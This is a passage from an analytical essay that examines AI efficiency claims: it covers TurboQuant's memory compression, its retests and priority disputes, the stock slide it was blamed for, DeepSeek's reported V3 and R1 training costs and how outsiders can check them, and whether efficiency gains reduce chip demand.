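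Micron's shares lost 23% over six sessions, according to Stocktwits' *Micron Stock Extends Slide Despite 'Hottest Company' Nod From Trump*, but only about 8 of those 23 percentage points came on the two days that commentators linked to TurboQuant. The slide began after Micron published its quarterly results on 18 March. By the evening of 24 March the shares had already lost about 15%, as Torre News' *Micron stock sinks for a fourth straight day despite dominant earnings report* (2026) noted. They then fell another 3% and 7.2%, which brought the total to 23%.

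Even those 8 points had other possible causes. Micron had just raised its planned capital expenditure for the year by $5 billion, to more than $25 billion, and Jose and Lamba (2026) reported in *Micron shares fall on expanded plans despite strong AI earnings* that this unnerved investors. New factories mean more chips and probably lower prices later. Atif Malik of Citi cited concerns about rising capital expenditure in the following financial year and fears that profit margins were near their peak, according to TIKR's *Micron Stock Sell-off Intensifies As Shares Erase 2026 Gains*. Many shareholders also had large profits to protect, since Kioxia's shares had risen 700% since the end of August, and Micron's and SK Hynix's had more than tripled in a year.

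The falls were also too widespread for TurboQuant to explain all of them. Nvidia lost nearly 4% on 26 March, according to Channelchek's *Google's Memory Efficiency Breakthrough Sends Chip Stocks Tumbling*. Seagate's shares fell further than Micron's, even though Seagate mainly makes hard disks and the KV cache of a model in use sits in fast memory next to the processor. Investors could hardly have produced that result by carefully calculating how many memory chips TurboQuant would save.

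### What analysts said

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, called TurboQuant "Google's DeepSeek". Andrew Rocha of Wells Fargo said the method could lower memory costs and that, if many companies adopted it, people would soon ask how much memory the industry needed. But The Next Web reported that he also said demand for AI memory was strong, and that compression methods had existed for years without much effect on how much memory companies bought.

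Most other analysts thought the fall was exaggerated. Kim and JPMorgan's trading desk both cited the Jevons paradox, and Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis argued that removing a bottleneck leads to more powerful models that need better hardware. Ben Barringer of the investment manager Quilter Cheviot told CNBC that TurboQuant had added to the pressure on shares whose owners were already looking for a reason to sell. But he called it "evolutionary, not revolutionary", almost the same words Jefferies had used about R1. Andrew Jackson of Ortus Advisors expected TurboQuant to make little difference to demand because memory was so scarce.

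Jackson's point gives investors reason for both reassurance and concern. Buyers who can't get enough memory will use whatever compression frees, so sales may not fall. But memory makers owed their high profits to the shortage. Micron expected to keep about 80% of its next quarter's revenue as gross profit, and at that margin a 10% drop in prices would cut gross profit by 12.5% even if it sold the same number of chips. If investors believed companies would use the method, they could reasonably worry even if it eased the shortage only a little.

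### The vLLM study

The most useful test came in May 2026 from Kurtić, Goin and Marques at the software company Red Hat, who ran TurboQuant in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, they wrote that most earlier results came from small models and short texts, which put little strain on a compressed cache. They used four models ranging from 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to retrieve information from conversations of up to 256,000 tokens. The other four tests covered mathematics, science and programming, and required long answers in which errors in the cache could build up.

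They compared four versions of TurboQuant with the ordinary 16-bit cache and with FP8, the standard 8-bit format. The table leaves out a version with 3-bit keys and 4-bit values, which did about as badly as the 3-bit one.

| Cache format | Text that fits in memory, relative to 16-bit | Long-text score, Qwen3-30B | Output speed relative to 16-bit, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 45.8% | 100% |
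| FP8 | 2 | 43.1% | about 100% |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 2.4 | 43.0% | 75% |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | up to 3.4 | 42.3% | 75% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | up to 3.7 | 31.2% | 66% |

At 3 bits, the setting for which Google had claimed no loss, Qwen3-30B's score on long texts fell by almost a third. Most of the drop was on texts of 128,000 tokens or more, longer than any in the paper's hidden-sentence test. On the reasoning version of the same model, the average score for mathematics, science and programming fell by about 20 points. The largest model, MiniMax-M2.7, lost less, but its scores still fell by up to 8 points on the hardest tests. At 4 bits, the losses were much smaller, between 1 and 4 points on most tests.

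Responses also took roughly 10% to 68% longer with TurboQuant than with the 16-bit cache, depending on the version and the number of simultaneous requests. The chip has to convert the compressed numbers back to 16 bits before it can calculate attention, and this conversion takes longer as the cache grows. But with FP8, an H100 can calculate attention directly in 8 bits.

TurboQuant did help when memory ran out. Kurtić and colleagues sent a burst of requests to Llama-3.3-70B on four H100s, which left limited room for the cache. With the 16-bit format, the slowest requests waited about 17 seconds for their first token because there was no space for their text. Every version of TurboQuant cut this wait to less than 3.5 seconds, and FP8 cut it to about 1.3 seconds.

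The testers concluded that FP8 should remain the default. They suggested the 4-bit version for devices where memory is the main constraint and advised against using lower-bit settings without thorough testing.

The vLLM versions didn't follow the paper's method exactly. For example, they left the cache uncompressed in the first two and last two layers, which is one reason why 3 bits compressed it by a factor of 3.7 rather than 5.3. A better program for converting the numbers could also reduce the loss of speed. But FP8 would probably still be the better choice, because the 4-bit version fits at most 1.7 times as much text, which is a small gain in return for lower accuracy and slower responses.

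### The dispute with RaBitQ's inventors

In April 2026, Gao, Gou and colleagues compared TurboQuant with RaBitQ, a method some of them had published in 2024, in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*. RaBitQ also rotates vectors at random before rounding them, mainly for searching large vector databases. TurboQuant's developers had claimed that it outperformed RaBitQ, but RaBitQ did better in most of the new tests. Gao and his colleagues also could not reproduce some of the TurboQuant paper's results with the code its team had released. They have an obvious interest in this outcome, since they were defending their own method.

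But some of their complaints don't depend on trusting them. The TurboQuant paper reports that RaBitQ took 2,268 seconds to compress a set of vectors with 1,536 numbers each, while TurboQuant took 0.0013 seconds, making it more than a million times as fast. Gao, RaBitQ's first author, writes in a public complaint, *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, that this gap arose because the TurboQuant team ran its own Python translation of RaBitQ on a single processor core and ran TurboQuant on an A100 GPU. The paper mentions that RaBitQ ran on an ordinary processor, but not that it used only one core. Gao quotes a May 2025 email in which Majid Daliri, TurboQuant's second author, admitted that the team had switched off parallel processing and that this was why RaBitQ was so slow.

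Gao also complained that the paper called RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees "suboptimal" without giving an argument and didn't mention that RaBitQ used the same rotation step.

Daliri replied on the conference's public review site, according to a summary in Machine Heart's *TurboQuant's Alleged Misconduct*. He said that random rotation was a standard technique older than RaBitQ, and that TurboQuant's new contribution was to work out the exact distribution of the rotated numbers and the best way to round them. He accepted that RaBitQ's guarantee was optimal after all and promised to correct the paper. He also argued that the speed comparison wasn't central to the paper, and that the critics had spoken up only after TurboQuant became famous. That last point is hard to accept, because the email Gao quotes shows that the critics had raised the speed comparison ten months before the blog post.

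Another group, also an interested party, claimed to have been first. Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, argue that the basic version of TurboQuant is a special case of EDEN, their own method from 2022. EDEN multiplies the restored vector by a scaling factor, which TurboQuant in effect sets to 1. Their results suggest that the scaling factor makes little difference to the basic version, where EDEN's error on vectors of 128 numbers was only 0.1% to 2.3% lower, but a large difference to the version that corrects for bias, where EDEN with 2 bits was more accurate than TurboQuant with 3. They also repeated the TurboQuant paper's tests of vector accuracy and database search using Google's code, and EDEN did better in all of them.

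If Ben-Basat and colleagues are right, much of what alarmed investors in March 2026 had been public for nearly four years, so it was weaker evidence that memory buyers would soon need fewer chips.

Tim Dettmers, known for his work on running language models in 8 and 4 bits, has no similar claim to the invention. Dettmers (2026) wrote in May that he and others could not replicate the paper, that the performance wasn't great anyway, and that people should stop using TurboQuant as a benchmark. His short post gave no figures, so it adds less evidence than the vLLM study, but its conclusion is similar.

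### Adoption and the memory market afterwards

TechInformed's *google publishes turboquant to ease ai memory strain* pointed out that Google published no plan to use TurboQuant in its products when it promoted the method. The vLLM developers added it as an option. TurboQuant may be better suited to vector databases, which store text or images as vectors so that people can search them by meaning. Qdrant, which sells one, tested the 4-bit version against its existing 8-bit compression. TurboQuant took half the space, and its search results were about 1 percentage point worse on two datasets and up to 4.6 points better on two others. Elastic, a competitor that was also testing a product it sells, reported that its own method was 10 to 40 times as fast as TurboQuant on ordinary processors, which many databases run on.

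Memory stayed scarce. By the end of March, Micron's shares had lost over 30% in eight sessions, but on 25 June, after record results, they jumped 17% to about $1,229, far above their level before the slide. Moadel (2026), in *Micron Soars 17%, SanDisk Jumps 15%, Western Digital Climbs 13%*, described the AI memory demand behind the results as worth $100 billion. Apple blamed the cost of memory for price rises on its products. In July, Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were planning to expand production quickly, and that memory shares had dropped sharply again. The shares were still volatile on 19 October, when SanDisk gained 7%, SK Hynix 5% and Micron 4%. Moadel (2026), in *Memory Stocks Rally as Tech Selloff Unwinds*, attributed that rally to fading fears about AI spending.

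TurboQuant can't have reduced memory orders much by the summer, because its inventors had announced no plans to use it and vLLM's testers advised most people not to choose it. This evidence doesn't rule out some effect on demand, since memory might have been even scarcer without it.

The claim only partly passed the first of the three tests. It was roughly right that TurboQuant could cut the cache to about a quarter of its size with little loss of accuracy, but wrong that it could cut it sixfold with no loss, and the eightfold speed-up was measured against an unusual baseline. The claim did worse on the second test, because larger models, longer texts and realistic traffic revealed losses that Google's experiments had not. On the third, there is no sign that anyone bought less memory because of it. TurboQuant would belong with the retested training methods and model designs that held up in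 part, and in March the base rate gave no good reason to expect more.

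## What does a reported training cost include, and can outsiders check it?

A few GPUs were enough to test TurboQuant, but repeating DeepSeek's training of V3 would take about 2,000 chips for two months. Even then, it would only show what the run cost whoever repeated it, not what DeepSeek spent. Outsiders can check parts of the reported $5.576 million much more cheaply, but they first need to know what DeepSeek counted.

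### What DeepSeek counted

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost calculated by multiplying the GPU-hours of the final run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H800, rather than by adding up DeepSeek's actual bills. Nearly all the hours went to pre-training, in which the model learned to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then trained it to handle longer texts and to follow instructions. The company later used the same method and price to calculate R1's training cost.

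| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, a preliminary model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek probably paid no hourly rent for its GPUs. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that the company runs most of its own data centres.

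Still, $2 an hour per GPU is a reasonable price. Epoch AI treats it as the general market rate for an H100 in 2024. Denain and Wu allow for $1.50 to $3, which would put DeepSeek-V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the cloud company RunPod's April 2026 prices for H100s, $2.49 to $2.69. At those prices, V3 would cost about $7 million to $7.5 million.

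Owning the chips costs about as much as renting them. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, puts the cost of a GPU at $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, and says that operating costs could add 50% to 100%. The total is then $1.71 to $2.28 an hour for a chip in constant use. The choice of price therefore can't explain the difference between a tenfold and a hundredfold saving.

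### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek stated that its total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model and retrain it to see how much that part matters. Such work can be expensive. One of V3's main savings came from multi-head latent attention, a design carried over from DeepSeek's previous model, V2, that shrinks the KV cache by about 93%. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing it.

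The total also excludes staff pay and the work of collecting and cleaning data. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek employs about 150 people. If they earned an average of $200,000 a year, an invented figure for illustration, their pay alone would be $30 million a year, more than five times the reported cost of V3.

An hourly rental price covers a chip only while the training job uses it. In the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, cost on the order of $1 billion to buy. That is about $20,000 each, so the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would cost about $41 million. A company that owned no chips and couldn't rent any would need that money before it could start training, although it would still have the chips at the end.

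V3's reported training cost also almost certainly leaves out the cost of training a model in the R1 series, whose outputs taught V3 some of its reasoning during post-training. Few people noticed this omission. DeepSeek counted only 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training, while R1 itself took 41,000. R1 was in turn trained from V3's base model, so a full account of either model's cost has to include the cost of the other.

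### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, alongside a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. The breakdown in the table comes from the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

R1 began as V3-Base, the version of V3 produced by pre-training and the training on longer texts. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in subjects like mathematics and programming, and training makes the methods that led to correct answers more likely. The $294,000 is therefore the cost of teaching an existing model to reason. Adding the cost of the base model brings the total to about $5.86 million by DeepSeek's accounting.

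More than two-thirds of the $294,000 went to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone on 512 H800s for 198 hours. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to write example solutions for R1, then trained R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. The total counts only H800 hours, so it excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used A100s.

Much of the press misread these numbers. CTV News carried a Reuters report that set the $294,000 beside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. This compares DeepSeek's last training stage with OpenAI's first, and makes OpenAI look at least 340 times as expensive. Adding the cost of V3-Base lowers that minimum to 17. The report also gave R1's total training time as 80 hours, which would have cost only $82,000. The subheading of Scientific American's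 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of the model at $300,000, though the article explained that the base model had cost about $6 million more.

The breakdown also gave some evidence on an earlier disagreement. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because the amount would reveal a larger fleet than people believed. Amodei had guessed that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". The published figure, 5% of V3's GPU-hours, fits Amodei's guess much better, but it can't settle the disagreement because it comes from DeepSeek. It resembles what another Chinese company, MiniMax, reported. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), MiniMax also used 512 H800s, for three weeks of reinforcement learning on its M1 model, at a cost of $0.53 million.

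### Checking the hours

The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token makes it possible to check V3's GPU-hours. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so pre-training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2.788 million GPU-hours are almost exactly 10 billion seconds, so each chip averaged about 330 trillion FLOP per second, or about a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. Counting only the pre-training hours raises this to 35%. The reported hours are plausible because both results are near the lower end of the normal range for large training runs, and V3 did much of its calculation in 8 bits, which is faster than 16-bit calculation.

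This test would have exposed a tenfold understatement. If DeepSeek had claimed 280,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to run at more than three times its peak 16-bit speed, which is impossible even with 8-bit calculation.

A smaller error would be much harder to catch. For 8-bit training on an H800, Denain and Wu assume a peak of about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, less than double the 16-bit peak, and a utilisation of 15% to 35%. On these assumptions, a model like V3 should take between 1.7 million and 4 million GPU-hours and cost between $2.6 million and $12 million at their range of rents. DeepSeek's figures are well within both ranges, but figures a quarter higher would also have been within them.

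Other developers' reports are consistent with this. Apertus-70B, an open model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in roughly 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. By the same rule, this took about 1.9 times as much calculation as V3 and 2.2 times as many GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 11 times as many active parameters as V3, and Meta reported 11 times as many GPU-hours. With similar amounts of training text, the difference in active parameters would account for the whole gap. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design required much less calculation, so its chips didn't need to run unusually fast.

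Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a separate estimate of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours in November 2025. He called the agreement with DeepSeek's figures "remarkably good". His cost estimate was only $2.9 million because he assumed $10,000 per chip per year and excluded operating costs.

The agreement on hours is partly luck, though, because two of Press's choices nearly cancel out. He counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves his total compared with the usual rule. He also assumes that most of V3's training used texts of 32,000 tokens, which adds about 76% for attention, but DeepSeek moved to texts of that length only after pre-training. The simpler calculation is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

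### What the check can't catch

The calculation relies on DeepSeek's own numbers. V3's weights are public, so anyone can confirm its size, but as Amodei points out, outsiders can't confirm how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens for twice as many hours and halved both numbers in its report, the calculation would give the same speed per chip.

Outsiders also cannot see failed runs. DeepSeek reported that V3's training had no irrecoverable loss spikes and that it never had to return to an earlier version. That may well be true, but if an earlier attempt had failed after a month, DeepSeek could have counted it as prior research, and the figures for the successful run would look the same.

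The calculation also would not show whether DeepSeek used other chips. H100s and H800s have the same peak speed and differ mainly in how fast they exchange data with other chips, so a run on smuggled H100s would fit the calculation equally well.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It had also ordered many H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them another $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with its owner, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

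Many people repeated the figure of 50,000 chips, but not all of them had arrived at it independently. Amodei cites SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips, and he corrected his own earlier statements that all 50,000 were H100s. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI had also told CNBC that they were all H100s. NSDPI (2025), a policy institute at the University of Virginia, called the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips "unsubstantiated". It wrote that High-Flyer had bought an unknown number of H800s before the US banned them in October 2023.

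The argument about H100s is more serious because of US export controls. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The officials may have intelligence they can't publish, while Nvidia has an obvious interest in not having its chips smuggled. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek owned H100s but trained V3 on H800s.

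None of these estimates contradicts the $5.576 million figure. Patel and colleagues call it "wrong", but they object to its use as the total cost of the model. They compare this to treating the price of one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

If their own estimate is right, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3 and R1 together needed less than 1% of them. The 10,000 H800s alone could have completed V3's run in 12 days. DeepSeek would then have had ample computing capacity for experiments and failed attempts that don't appear in the reported cost. If it had only a few thousand H800s, it would have had much less.

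Amodei went further and argued that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs. He guessed that 50,000 chips put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major US companies. This seems generous to DeepSeek. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's compute budget for 2025 alone was about $17 billion, while SemiAnalysis put the cost of all DeepSeek's servers at $1.6 billion.

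### The distillation allegations

OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If V3 or R1 was trained this way, OpenAI had already paid for part of the work. DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours would still be correct, but a lab without access to such outputs would need more.

Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data "seems to be" from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But it acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. When *Nature*'s referees asked, DeepSeek also said that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI.

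DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't directly check its denial that it used OpenAI's examples to train R1. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the denial was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but he said other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method worked well enough without those examples. This is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek could have made R1 without them, but it doesn't show that it did.

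Anthropic later alleged, in a disclosure cited by Denain and Wu, that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot. This is relevant to how cheaply Chinese labs in general can catch up, but it is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024.

### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei took the $5.576 million at face value and argued that it was nothing special. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's rival to V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he put it at seven to ten months older than V3. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a margin equivalent to a twofold difference in training cost. By these estimates, V3 would be "on trend" at about an eighth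 of Sonnet's cost.

Amodei's factor of three to four corresponds to almost a full year of progress, slightly more than the age gap he gives. The table uses nine months instead, keeps his factor of two for quality, and shows what V3 should have cost at different rates of progress.

| Cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Twofold progress a year | Threefold | Fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5.9 million | $4.4 million | $3.5 million |
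| $30 million | $8.9 million | $6.6 million | $5.3 million |
| $50 million | $14.9 million | $11.0 million | $8.8 million |

Compared with the trend, DeepSeek's $5.6 million is somewhere between 1.6 times the expected cost and about 2.7 times cheaper. Even a 2.7-fold saving is far smaller than the hundredfold saving some investors had read about.

But the argument depends heavily on the factor of two for quality. Without it, every figure in the table would double, and V3 would be cheaper than expected in every case. The factor is hard to choose because it may depend on what the model is used for. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 42.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8%. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, V3 scored 90.2% and Sonnet 78.3%.

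Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote his essay to defend export controls on chips. Only Anthropic knows exactly what Sonnet cost. Still, he did not dispute DeepSeek's cost figure, although doing so would have been a way to belittle the company.

### One run against a whole budget

A CNBC article of November 2025, which OODA Loop excerpted, contrasted DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 with "the billions spent by OpenAI". Both amounts may be correct, but one is for a single final run and the other is for a whole company. The apparent saving changes enormously with the choice of comparison:

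| V3's final run compared with | Amount | How many times V3's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 | $5 billion | about 900 |
| DeepSeek's own servers (SemiAnalysis estimate) | $1.6 billion | about 290 |
| All of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 | $500 million | about 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training | $20–50 million | 4 to 9 |
| GPT-4o's final run (Epoch AI estimate) | 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 to 15 |

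The last two rows compare individual models and suggest a saving of roughly 3 to 15 times, while the first row gives 900 times. Using the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute in 2026 would raise that ratio to about 9,000, even though V3's cost would be the same.

OpenAI looks as thrifty as DeepSeek if you count only the compute used to train one model. Its open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, around 2,000 times as much. CNBC's method would treat that gap as a difference in efficiency, even though both figures are for OpenAI.

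OpenAI's totals are less certain than DeepSeek's GPU-hours. Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, before the year ended. These gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put 2024 spending on research compute at $2 billion. For the largest final run, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The low assumptions together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ones about $1.2 billion. The ratio of 90 in the table could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more, but even that is small compared with the tenfold difference between 90 and 900.

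Some of the gap in total spending may reflect a real advantage for followers. Denain and Wu point out that a frontier lab has to test many ideas to find out which ones work. A later lab can skip many of the failures by reading the papers, hearing the rumours, or simply knowing that something is possible. The leaders can't save money this way, so a follower's low cost is a poor reason to expect the leaders to buy fewer chips.

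### The $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on its earlier K2, on 6 November 2025. CNBC reported that it cost $4.6 million to train. CNBC attributed the figure to an unnamed source familiar with the matter, according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

A few days later, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said in answer to questions on Reddit that the figure "is not an official number" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). He did not say the figure was false or give a better one, and he added that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments.

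The $4.6 million figure is about right for one large run. Moonshot's team said it used H800s, and at $2 per GPU-hour the money pays for 2.3 million GPU-hours. At the speed of V3's chips, this would be about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 86% of the compute used to pre-train V3. The figure seems far too high for the reasoning stage alone, if R1's $294,000 is a fair comparison. The source may therefore have meant the pre-training of K2, or K2 and the reasoning stage together, but this is a guess.

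DeepSeek's claim was much easier to test, because DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, token count and assumed price. A dollar figure alone from an anonymous source gives outsiders almost nothing to check. Lv still wrote that $4.6 million would be less than V3 or GPT-3 had cost, and many readers must have concluded that training was still getting cheaper.

### The stock-market filings of January 2026

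Two Chinese labs had to disclose more when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. Z.ai reported $216 million for the year to June 2025, a figure that covers only what it paid other companies for computing and excludes any hardware of its own.

MiniMax is a rare case in which outsiders can see both a small headline cost and the budget around it. The $0.53 million it reported for M1's reinforcement learning was less than 0.4% of its R&D compute spending for the year. Denain and Wu estimate that all its final training runs together made up about 23%. That share is uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the spending on final runs, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

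DeepSeek has published no such accounts, but the other labs' proportions allow a rough estimate of its total. If final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply total R&D compute spending of about $26 million to $61 million for the two models. DeepSeek may have experimented much more or much less than those labs did. Still, tens of millions of dollars is a better starting estimate of what it would take to develop such models than either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion.

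## Does a real efficiency gain reduce the hardware bought?

DeepSeek's saving on V3 was probably real, though far smaller than the hundredfold saving in some accounts. A company that can do the same work with a sixth of the chips needs fewer of them, as many investors reasoned in January 2025. But people also use AI more when it is cheaper, and if use grows enough, the industry buys more chips than before.

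This is the Jevons paradox, which Satya Nadella invoked on the day of Nvidia's record loss when he predicted that the use of AI would skyrocket. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared even though James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for each task. The day after Nadella's post, Bank of America analysts told clients that smarter and cheaper models would lead businesses to adopt AI faster (Fortune, 2025). Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, calls the paradox "the mantra of the era", although he thinks whether it will pay for the data centres is still up for debate.

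### The break-even point

An efficiency gain can raise or lower hardware demand, depending mainly on how strongly people respond to price. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, written ε. If use varies with price to the power −ε, halving the price raises use by 41% when ε is 0.5 and doubles it when ε is 1.

Suppose a new method cuts the hardware needed for each task by a factor *e*, and the seller passes the whole saving on to customers. The price falls by the same factor, so people run e^ε times as many tasks, each on 1/e as much hardware. Multiplying the two gives

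new hardware ÷ old hardware = e^ε × 1/e = e^(ε − 1)

For a sixfold gain, the results are:

| Elasticity (ε) | Number of tasks | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 times as many | 0.41 times as much |
| 1 | 6 times as many | the same |
| 1.3 | 10.3 times as many | 1.7 times as much |

Hardware demand grows only if ε is above 1. The number of tasks grows in every row, so a boom in AI use after a price cut doesn't by itself show that Nadella was right.

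A sixfold efficiency gain would save 83% of the hardware if the number of tasks stayed the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra tasks reduce the saving to 59%, so 29% of the expected saving is lost. Energy economists would call this a rebound of 29%, and the Jevons paradox is a rebound of more than 100%.

Customers' total spending also changes by a factor of e^(ε − 1), as long as prices change in proportion to hardware costs. This is useful because outsiders can often see what customers spend but not how many chips a service runs on.

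### Profits, shortages and better models

The seller may keep some of the saving as profit. If a sixfold efficiency gain cuts the price only to a third, then at an elasticity of 1.3 people run 4.2 times as many tasks, each needing a sixth of the hardware, and hardware demand falls by 30%. Competition can also lower prices without any efficiency gain. Each task then needs as much hardware as before, so every extra task adds to demand.

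It is hard to tell from outside whether a price cut reflects greater efficiency or a lower profit margin. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the cut to savings from running the model more efficiently, which GPT-5.6 itself helped to achieve. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that at its old price Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Luna now needs a fifth of the hardware per token if the whole cut came from efficiency, but as much as before if it all came from OpenAI's profit margin.

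The formula also fails when chips are scarce. According to quotations collected by Tunguz, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in mid-2026 that the company was still "supply constrained", and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected to be short of capacity in 2026 and probably 2027. Companies in this position buy nearly every chip they can get. A more efficient model lets them serve customers who would otherwise have waited, but it doesn't reduce their chip orders until no customers are left waiting.

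Elasticity also changes as people get enough of something. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because more computing keeps producing better answers. That may be true of hard mathematics, but buyers will stop paying for more computing when the improvement isn't worth the price. Some uses seem to have reached this point already. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They found that a leading model's share of tokens halves in about nine weeks in programming, as newer models arrive, but doesn't decline in translation, which suggests that people who translate text are content with the quality they have.

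Finally, the saving may go into better models instead of lower prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price per token that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly constant during 2025. Customers switched to more capable models as these appeared. Some top prices have risen. Tunguz notes that Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 5. If a lab uses a sixfold gain to run a model that needs six times the calculation, each task takes as much hardware as before. Demand then depends on how much extra work the better model attracts, which the elasticity formula does not account for.

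### Growth after January 2025

Demand for AI hardware kept growing after R1. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later, Taboga reports, and its quarterly revenue has since passed $115 billion. Traffic on OpenRouter grew much faster:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four leading US labs, trillion tokens | Their share |
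|---|---|---|---|
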